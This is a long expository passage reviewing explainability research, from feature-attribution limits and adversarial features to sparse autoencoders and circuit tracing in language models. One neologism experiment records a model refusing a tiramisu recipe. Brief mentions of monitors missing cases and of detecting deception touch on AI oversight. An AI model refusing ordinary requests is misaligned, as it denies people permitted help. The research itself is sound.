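Bassan, Huang and Katz find that the problem becomes much easier if the explanation is about the model's average behaviour. In the loan example, two random applicants get the same decision 62.5 per cent of the time. This rises to 75 per cent if they match on whether they are new to their jobs, and to 100 per cent if they also match on whether they have a guarantor. On average, extra facts never make the prediction worse, although they did for the individual applicant. A program can therefore drop unnecessary features one by one. This takes polynomial time for any model that runs quickly, including a large network, if the program calculates the averages from a fixed set of data. The program can also find a set of features whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest.

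Such explanations could help an auditor learn which features a lender's model relies on. They would not tell the applicant why she was refused, and explaining her refusal remains NP-hard.

### What the worst case leaves open

These hardness results describe the worst case, and the cases people ask about may be easier. For example, the search for shortest reasons was usually quick in the trees that Audemard and colleagues trained. Barceló and colleagues name the focus on the worst case as one limitation of their work, and suggest looking for properties of a model that better predict the difficulty in practice.

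Some methods solve an easier, related problem instead. Koriche and colleagues explain a decision with a weighted sum of at most k features. Finding the best such sum for a network is as hard as the probabilistic problem above, because the program has to work out how often the model's output differs among all cases that receive the same total. They replace this error with one that is easy to estimate, namely how poorly the sum predicts the model's output on random variations of the case. They prove that the first error is at most (1 + e^−σ)ᵏ times the second, where σ measures how closely the variations cluster around the original case. With two features, this factor is 4 if the variations are spread evenly over all possible cases, and about 1.3 if σ is 2. One of their programs solved the easier problem and proved its solutions optimal within seconds for small and medium data sets, but not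 for the largest.

### Why attribution scores do not predict the effect of a change

In another example, Koriche and colleagues explain an interest rate of 8 per cent by attributing −3 points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history. Most feature attributions have a similar form. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of the most popular methods cannot be relied on to show what an applicant should change.

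The methods, SHAP and *integrated gradients*, both compare a case with a *baseline*, such as the training data or a typical borrower. SHAP replaces the typical borrower's facts with the applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when each fact is replaced. For the three-neuron loan network and the same typical borrower as before, this gives 4.400 for time in the job, 1.365 for the debt share and 0.975 for the missed payment. Integrated gradients moves all the facts together from the baseline to the applicant's values, in tiny steps, and adds up each fact's effect along the way.

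People often cite two properties in favour of both methods. The methods are *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for the baseline. The three SHAP scores above add up to 6.74, which is the difference between the applicant's score and the typical borrower's, while the simpler method of replacing one fact at a time gave a total of 8.54. Both methods are also *linear*: if the model adds up separate effects of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own effect.

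Completeness ties the attributions to a baseline that may be far from the case being explained. Suppose an applicant to the loan network has the original applicant's debts and missed payment, but has been in her job for five years and asks for £160,000. The baseline is a borrower who differs only in asking for £10,000. The network gives both a score of −4.66. Since the loan amount is the only difference between them, both methods give it an attribution of zero. Yet the applicant's score would fall to −5.26 if she asked for £100,000 and rise to −4.26 if she asked for £200,000. A reader who saw only the attribution would probably conclude that the amount does not matter.

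The sign of an attribution can also mislead. Asking for £130,000 instead of £120,000 would make her look riskier, even though the amount's score of −0.40 at £120,000 seems to mean that asking for more makes her look safer.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen with any complete and linear method, under three fairly mild assumptions. The features must vary continuously around the case. The baseline must include some values outside the range of changes the user asks about, and one distant training example is enough. The type of model must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with a wide choice of behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

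Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly. Under these assumptions, there is a model whose output rises and another whose output falls, and the method gives both the same attributions because differences further away cancel the difference near the case. A user who sees only the attributions must treat the two models alike. If she answers "rises" with probability p, she is right about the rising model with probability p and about the falling one with probability 1 − p. These two probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the attributions and tossed a coin.

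This too is a worst-case result, and attributions may be informative for a particular trained network. But a user who has only the scores can't tell whether hers is such a network. Bilodeau and colleagues also find failures on average, both in theory for simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight data sets. They quote a published study of clinical trials that mistakenly took near-zero Shapley values, which SHAP calculates, to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival in the trial.

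Despite the theorem, attributions still divide up the difference in output between a case and its baseline, and for a model that is linear everywhere they also predict the effect of a change. For a very small change, the *gradient*, which is the slope of the output at that case, predicts the effect without a baseline. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even for such small changes, because distant cases still influence their scores.

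For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. In the loan example, one extra run at £170,000 gives a score of −4.56 and shows that a slightly larger loan would count against the applicant. A hundred runs would trace the effect of the loan amount in detail. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features change together, since trying every combination of 100 values for each of ten features would take 10²⁰ runs.

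## Experiments on features that people do not recognise

An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, works from pixels instead of named inputs like those in the loan examples. Training determines which patterns in the pixels it uses. Some may be patterns that people also use, such as ears and tails. Others may predict the right answer even though people cannot see them. An explanation based on those patterns would mean little to its reader, even if it were short and faithful.

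### Photographs with the wrong labels

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a model get it wrong. A photograph may still look like a dog while the classifier labels it a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these errors come from patterns that really do distinguish cats from dogs. Researchers had previously tended to treat such errors as aberrations.

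They define a feature as any calculation f that turns an image x into a number. Suppose there are two classes, with y = 1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs, and f averages zero over all images. The feature is *useful* if y × f(x) is above zero on average, so f tends to be high for cats and low for dogs. It is *robust* if this average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is *non-robust*.

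A feature can be useful even if people cannot see it, as a made-up example shows. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number is 0.02 standard deviations above the midpoint in the average cat picture and 0.02 below it in the average dog picture, and otherwise varies at random. Nobody could see such a small difference, but the sum of all 3,072 numbers would fall on the correct side of its midpoint about 87 per cent of the time. Lowering every number in a cat picture by 0.04 standard deviations would move the sum to a value typical of dog pictures without visibly changing the image.

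Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, a collection of more detailed ones. The procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original photographs.
2. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog, and choose a target class, for example "cat".
3. Change the pixels slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the classifier labels the photograph a cat.
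4. Store the changed photograph with the label "cat". To a person it is a dog with the wrong label.
5. Train a new classifier on these photographs alone.
6. Test the new classifier on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

In one version, they chose the target class at random. In another, the original class determined the target, so every dog might be labelled "cat". The table gives the new classifiers' accuracy on ordinary photographs.

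| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random targets, the visible content of a photograph has almost no connection with its label, so the new classifier had to learn from the slight changes. The fixed targets are a harder test. A classifier that relied on visible features would have learned to call dog-shaped animals "cats" and mislabelled every ordinary dog. The classifier trained on fixed targets was right 43.7 per cent of the time, so the slight changes must have carried real information about how the classes differ.

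The patterns do not seem to be specific to one network. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other kinds of network on the fixed-target photographs. The kinds that learned most from the photographs were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original classifier, as one would expect if different networks learn the same patterns from the data.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They argue that methods that adjust an explanation to make it look more sensible hide features that the model uses. They would change the training instead. In another experiment, they rebuilt the training photographs to keep mainly the features used by a classifier that resists small changes. Ordinary training on the rebuilt photographs produced a classifier that was much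 harder to fool. But a model that stops using non-robust features may lose some accuracy, because those features help it to predict.

Replies to the paper narrowed the claim without overturning it. Gabriel Goh found that a little information about visible features leaks into the random-target labels, enough to explain a small part of the accuracy. This leakage can't explain the fixed-target result, where the visible features point to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool a model, but a new model trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", blind spots in a particular set of parameters, and distinguishes them from examples that use non-robust features.

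*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the claim by setting a higher standard for usefulness. If non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose image representations from them alone. This is a fair test of how much such features capture about the world, but it matters less for explaining a particular classifier, which may rely on a pattern that is useless for other tasks.

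### Race in X-ray images

Ilyas and colleagues had to alter photographs to isolate the hidden patterns, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found evidence of one in ordinary hospital images. Radiologists widely believe that identifying a patient's race from a medical image is almost impossible. Gichoya and colleagues trained standard networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Black, White or Asian. They used three collections of chest X-rays, with about 680,000 images from about 209,000 patients, and smaller collections of CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of hands and necks.

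They report the results as an *AUC* (area under the curve). For Black patients, this is the chance that the network gives a higher "Black" score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 on new chest X-rays from the collection used in training, 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from the other collections, 0.87 to 0.96 on whole CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

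The networks could still predict race from badly degraded images. When a filter removed coarse shapes and kept fine detail, the radiologists on the team could not recognise the images as X-rays, yet performance remained high. The opposite filter, which keeps coarse shapes, reduced performance substantially only when the images were visibly very blurred. At a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels the AUC was above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. Random noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80.

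Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the cue. They tried to predict race from facts that might differ between groups, without the images:

- Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55.
- Breast density and age together gave 0.61.
- The diagnoses attached to the chest X-rays gave at most 0.61.
- Age, sex, disease and body build combined gave 0.65 at best.

Black patients have denser bones on average, so the researchers also trimmed the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone appears. The AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95. Networks trained on images from only one hospital or one type of machine still predicted race, so differences in equipment are an unlikely explanation.

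The researchers could not find the cue in any one part of the body either. A *saliency map* is a feature attribution that marks the areas of an image with the most influence on the output. When the researchers covered the marked areas, the AUC fell but remained at 0.67 or above. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, divided each chest X-ray into nine squares. The AUC for telling White patients from the others was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square the researchers removed. A network given only one square from the top row reached 0.87 or 0.88, but one given only the bottom middle square reached 0.60. The information seems to be present almost everywhere, though in unequal amounts, so a map that highlights part of an image explains such a cue poorly.

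These failures do not prove that the networks use a feature people have no word for. Gichoya and colleagues allow that a combination of familiar features could be partly responsible. Their test of combined features used a few recorded facts, and an X-ray shows a patient's build in far more detail than a body-mass index does. Disease may also matter more than their conclusion implies, because a network they trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. Balancing the data may have left fewer images to learn from, though, so the drop is hard to interpret.

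Other studies have predicted race much less accurately. Gichoya and colleagues cite one by Jabbour and colleagues that reached an AUC of 0.66 on chest X-rays from 1,296 patients, and suggest that its training method may explain the difference. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart). Its models predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their race predictions were less accurate and did not carry over well to other institutions. The experiments suggested that these models inferred race from known characteristics that differ between groups. This makes it more credible that models also use a mixture of known cues to predict race from X-rays, but does not prove it.

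A network can contain information that doesn't affect its decisions. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, froze its parameters and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. The disease network had therefore picked up information about race without being trained to, but this test can't show that its diagnoses depended on that information. One way to check would be to remove the cue to race from an image and see whether the diagnosis changes, but this is very difficult when nobody knows what the cue is.

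A radiologist reviewing the images would not notice if a model made more errors for Black patients, because she can't see patients' race in the images. Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend checking models' performance separately by race, sex and age, which can reveal unequal errors even if nobody can explain them.

### Teaching a machine's chess ideas to grandmasters

If an unfamiliar feature is useful, people might be able to learn it. Chess is convenient for testing this because researchers can check a player's move against that of a much stronger program. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search procedure uses the network to explore how the game might continue. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues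 (2025) looked inside the network for ideas missing from human play and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

They represent a concept as a list of weights v, one for each value in a layer of the network. A position's score for the concept is the weighted sum of these values. The researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with others that it judged worse, and searched for weights that met this condition:

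minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's internal activity after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is its activity after t moves of a worse one. The preferred continuation must score at least as high as the worse one at every t. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes most weights to zero, so the concept includes little that is irrelevant. For example, if AlphaZero prefers a plan because it makes the pieces more active, the weights should pick out internal values that rise with piece activity. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

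The researchers looked for advanced ideas only in positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. Many of the resulting concepts still applied to just one position or were already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice.

As one filter, the researchers tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. They trained the earlier version on some of the concept's positions, tested it on the rest and compared its progress with the progress it made when trained on random positions. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

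The other filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In one late layer, the activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. A concept passed if directions from AlphaZero's games always reproduced it more closely than the same number of directions from human games. This test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 20 of every 1,000 survived both filters. The test covers only what people have played, and grandmasters may know some ideas that rarely appear in their games.

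The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

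| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score went from 25 to 47 per cent correct. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opposing king's defences, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work, and without it White would have been lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, and Schut and colleagues say the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines them.

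*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also describes a failure. AlphaZero repeatedly preferred gaining space to winning back a lost pawn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such puzzle before the teaching, but missed the corresponding idea in a later one. Grandmasters also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

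The sample is too small to show much more than that such teaching may be possible, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with whole numbers of puzzles and the rises and falls above, the usual formula gives at least 0.32. If the teaching had no effect and each of the ten concept scores that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would rise in about one in 18 such studies. No comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for players of this strength.

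### Whether people need new words

The grandmasters learned from examples, but a patient or a loan applicant can't study dozens of puzzles to understand one decision. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes that people and models should share new words for concepts that existing words do not fit. It gives "doomscroll" as an example of people already doing this among themselves. A good new word would be general enough to use often and specific enough to tell the listener something.

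A new word would also remind researchers that a model's concept may differ from the human one it resembles. Hewitt and colleagues cite a unit in a language model that OpenAI researchers named the "sentiment neuron". Its activity matched the sentiment of film reviews reasonably well, but the familiar name makes it easy to overlook cases where the two differ. Calling neuron A in the loan network "financial strain" carries the same risk.

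Chess also offers evidence for the opposing view, that models mostly arrive at concepts people already have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's internal activity, although its training included no human games and did not reward human-like play. A method that searched for patterns without human labels also found several that people could interpret. These results are compatible with the grandmaster study, which deliberately discarded familiar concepts and so can't show how common unfamiliar ones are. Neither study measures what share of AlphaZero's decisions depends on each kind of concept.

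One could also accept that some concepts are new and describe them with longer combinations of existing words. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible for any concept, but they compare it to describing a house every time one mentions it. Without the word "house", people also could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it weakens the claim in their title. If a long description is enough, existing vocabulary can explain the model, and new words save space once readers have learned them.

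Hewitt and colleagues also argue that larger models will not naturally come to share human concepts. They expect adversarial examples to persist and think systems with superhuman skills will widen the gap between human and machine concepts.

To show how a new word could work, researchers added one to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model that represents each word as a list of numbers. They trained the new word's numbers so that prompts containing the word made preferred answers more likely. They changed nothing else in the model, so it behaves exactly as before when the prompt doesn't contain the new word.

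One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. Gemma never met the length requirement in the tests when the request used "ensure", but met it much more often with the new word. A second new word was used to request varied answers. Without it, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7 when trying to find a secret number from 1 to 9, and had only about a 20 per cent chance of finding the number in 100 guesses. The new word raised this chance considerably. Both experiments taught the model concepts that people already have words for, length and variety.

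Only the third experiment went in the other direction. Gemma generated several answers to each request and scored them, and the researchers trained a word to stand for the difference between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, Gemma wrote effusive ones and gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 5. Requests for "extremely not" good answers averaged 3.2 and could produce a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe. The word revealed something about how the model scores answers, but "effusive" and "refusal" describe the finding well enough.

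Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, extended the method to concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, and asked models to describe each new word in plain language. They tested each description by replacing the word with it in a prompt and checking whether the model's behaviour changed in the same way. This check is useful because it does not depend on how convincing the description sounds. Some descriptions passed using what Hewitt and colleagues call "machine-only synonyms", ordinary words that have a similar effect on the model but seem unrelated to people. People cannot learn what the new word means from these descriptions, even though the vocabulary is familiar.

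## Taking language models apart: what their internal features show

Someone has to find an unfamiliar feature before people can learn a word for it, and a language model has billions of parameters to search. Researchers can avoid the problem of size by studying strange features in a small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) took apart a small *transformer*, the type of network behind nearly all language models. It had about 227,000 parameters, and its only task was addition.

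### A network that adds with waves

The network adds whole numbers from 0 to 112 and starts again at 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. For example, 50 + 70 gives 7, which is 120 minus 113. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised those sums and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the other sums right, so it must have learned a method.

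The method does not involve carrying digits. The network turns each number into an angle, as if moving the hand of a clock, and then adds the angles. It uses five such clocks, which run at different speeds. On one of them, each unit turns the hand by 14/113 of a circle, or about 44.6 degrees. For 50 + 70, the steps on this clock are:

1. Ignoring complete turns, 50 units bring the hand to 70.1 degrees and 70 units bring it to 242.1 degrees.
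2. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. These are 0.341 and 0.940 for the number 50, and −0.468 and −0.884 for the number 70.
3. A formula from school trigonometry gives the cosine of the combined angle: (0.341 × −0.468) − (0.940 × −0.884) = 0.67. A similar formula gives its sine, −0.74. Together they describe an angle of 312.2 degrees, which is where 7 units would bring the hand.
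4. For each possible answer from 0 to 112, the network computes the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the combined angle. For 7 there is no gap, so the cosine is 1.

This clock alone could not identify the answer, because eight units make almost one full turn and 15 would score 0.998, nearly the same as 7. The other four clocks turn by 111.5, 130.6, 133.8 and 165.7 degrees per unit, and the network adds the results from all five. If they count equally, 7 scores 5 and 8 scores −1.97. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 23 and 104, score 2.59.

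Nanda and colleagues checked this account by changing the network. They replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with formulas that each used a single clock speed, and its accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five speeds from the output made the predictions worse, while removing everything else improved them. The explanation is therefore highly faithful to what the network does, and anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow it. The network adds in a strange way, but people could describe it fully in terms they already had.

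The analysis took a great deal of manual work for one simple task, and simpler parameters would not have made it easier. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes networks trained on the same task with parameters limited to two or three values. These networks learned similar methods based on waves, and extra noise made them look slightly harder to interpret.

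### Three features in two neurons

Most neurons in the adding network follow a single clock speed, so researchers could study them one at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that neurons that correspond to one clear feature seem to be rare in large language models. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated topics.

The leading explanation is *superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a pattern of activity across several neurons and the patterns overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours and two neurons:

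| Colour | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

An activity of −0.5 in neuron 1 could mean green or blue, so the neuron has no single meaning. To measure how strongly a colour is present, one multiplies each neuron's activity by the colour's number for that neuron in the table and adds the results. If only red is present, the activities are 1 and 0, so the readings are 1 for red and −0.5 for both green and blue. The two false readings are *interference* between the patterns. A cut-off at zero, like the one in the loan network's neurons, removes them.

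Interference does more damage when colours occur together. With red and green, the neurons' activities add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The readings are then 0.5 each for red and green and −1 for blue, so the right colours remain but at half strength. With all three colours, the activities cancel out and every reading is zero.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gives the general formula for such small test networks:

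h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of the features' true strengths, h is the neurons' activity, W contains the numbers in the table, and x′ is the list of readings. ReLU is the cut-off at zero, and b is an adjustment learned in training; it is zero in the colour example.

Superposition works well only if few features are active at once. If each colour appears independently in one case out of 100, only about 1 per cent of the cases with any colour have more than one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore regards rare features as natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need patterns that overlap less. Researchers have demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, but it is still a hypothesis as an explanation of why neurons in large language models have several meanings.

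### Training a dictionary

If the hypothesis is right, researchers should look for patterns across neurons instead of studying neurons individually. A sparse autoencoder searches for such patterns automatically. It converts the activity at one point in a model into strengths for a long list of items, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activity by multiplying each item's pattern by its strength and adding the results. Training adjusts the patterns to minimise this total:

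reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original activity and the rebuilt version. In the simplest design, the sparsity penalty is the sum of the items' strengths, and researchers set its weight, λ. Both terms are needed because the autoencoder could use a mixture of hundreds of items for every input without the penalty, and would switch every item off without the reconstruction error.

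In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a variant called a *cross-layer transcoder*. It predicts the output of a model's neurons from their input, which lets researchers trace how one item affects later ones. The transcoder's sparsity penalty levels off as an item becomes stronger, so the penalty comes closer to a count of the active items. Their dictionaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, hold between 300,000 and 30 million items.

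To label an item, a researcher or another language model looks at passages of text that activate it and describes what they have in common. If the labels for 30 million items averaged five words each, reading them without a break would take about 14 months at the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang assume, so the dictionary is also too long to read. But only around a hundred items are active at each *token* (a word or piece of a word), so a reader who asks about one answer can ignore nearly all of them.

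### Objections to the dictionaries

Critics object that the items depend on the size of the dictionary. Suppose red and green often occur together in the colour example. A small dictionary represents the combination with two items, each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A larger one has room for a "yellow" item with the pattern 0.5 and 0.87. That item alone rebuilds the same activity, so the penalty falls to λ. Training therefore tends to split general items into more specific ones when the dictionary has room for them. Anthropic researchers described such splitting in real dictionaries in 2023.

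Defenders of the method reply that "dog" and "spaniel" can both be correct descriptions at different levels of detail. This is reasonable, but it means no single list of items is the only correct one for the model. Splitting can also mislead someone who relies on a single item. Once the yellow item exists, the red item may stay off when red and green occur together, so a monitor that watches only the red item will miss those cases.

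Dictionaries also leave part of a model's activity unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons of an 18-layer test model with items from their largest dictionary for it, the most likely next token stayed the same for only 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because it used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. To study a single prompt, they add correction terms that restore the exact output. These terms show how much the dictionary misses, but nobody can interpret them.

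The labels are imprecise too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) say their own short labels are very rough and miss considerable detail. A feature labelled "Texas" may respond to only some mentions of Texas, or to other things as well.

In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing. An automatic scoring method rated the features from these networks about as interpretable as features from trained ones. One explanation is that the text itself contains patterns, so a feature that responds to a particular word can get a clear label even if the network does nothing useful with that word. A clear label is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the feature. Better evidence comes from changing the feature's strength and checking whether the model's answer changes as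 the label suggests. A random network could not pass this test because it gives no sensible answers.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team had tried to use them to detect harmful requests, but a *linear probe*, a single weighted sum trained on labelled examples, did better on requests unlike those in the training data. This is a good reason to prefer a probe when researchers already know what they are looking for. It is weaker evidence against using sparse autoencoders to search for unexpected features, because a probe needs labelled examples of the feature. A probe can also detect information that the model does not use, as with race in the network trained to detect disease. Still, DeepMind's reassessment weakened confidence in the most popular tool for studying unfamiliar features.

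### Tracing one answer

A list of active items does not explain how they lead to an answer. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers began to draw *attribution graphs*, diagrams that show how the items influence each other. For each prompt, they proceed as follows:

1. They replace the model's neurons with items from the dictionary and add the correction terms. They also hold fixed the model's *attention*, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another. For this prompt, the rebuilt model has exactly the same output as the original.
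2. They draw an arrow from each active item to every later item that it affects directly. An item with a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.3 contributes 0.6. The arrows into an item add up to its total input.
3. They delete the items and arrows that have little influence on the answer.
4. They label the remaining items and group similar ones by hand.
5. They change the items' strengths in the original model and check whether the effects match the diagram.

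The contributions add up exactly because so much is fixed, as in the one-line formula for the loan applicant's score. Like that formula, the graph is valid for only one case. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of arrows. Step 3 typically removes nine-tenths of the items and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains, but often leaves hundreds of items and tens of thousands of arrows.

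Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In their graph of the model's computation, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A memorised link between the two cities would have made these two steps unnecessary. A shortcut to the answer also operates alongside them.

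The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas items, the Texas items weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the items for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. They also replaced the Texas items with the California items from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. These results are strong evidence that the Texas step affected the answer and that its label is roughly right, at least for this prompt.

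Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they present come from these successes, and even there the findings cover only a small part of what the model does. The rebuilt model may also reach the same output by a different route from the original, which is why the tests in step 5 matter.

The graphs also do not explain why attention moves information from one place to another. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the made-up name "National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, N, and asked it to complete the rest. The graph shows how the other three words lead to "DAG", but "National" appears to have almost no influence. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects attention.

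Anthropic estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand an attribution graph for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours for 30 words, a 3,000-word text would take 300 hours, even if effort grew only in proportion to length. For single short answers, attribution graphs reduce the problem of model size because a diagram with a few groups can replace millions of arrows. They also reduce the problem of unfamiliar features where the items in the graph have good labels and pass the tests.

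### Models with mostly zero parameters

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to train language models that would be easier to understand. They trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest connections between the parts of the model to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept across many neurons.

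To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each and searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each task while everything else was frozen at its average activity. These parts, which they call *circuits*, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance.

One circuit, which has nine connections, closes quotation marks in Python code. Python allows single or double quotation marks around a piece of text, but both ends must match. One neuron becomes active at any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, attention uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

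A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because extra tokens lower the average. Two opening brackets make up a fifth of ten tokens but only a fiftieth of 100. When they tested long lists, the model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Because the explanation correctly predicted an unexpected error, the result is much stronger evidence for it than a fit to known answers would be.

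These circuits ease both the size problem and the feature problem, but only for simple tasks in small models. Gao and colleagues chose three simple-looking circuits to study by hand, and each took a researcher about a day. Some concepts were still spread across several neurons. Setting more parameters to zero made the models easier to understand but worse at predicting text. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues consider the method infeasible for the most capable models. They also expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, even on optimistic assumptions.

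As a possible way to reduce the computing needed, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones and added a component that translates activity in one model into activity in the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. They call these results preliminary and suggest training sparse models of this kind only for important behaviours such as deception. This would take less computing than covering everything a model does.

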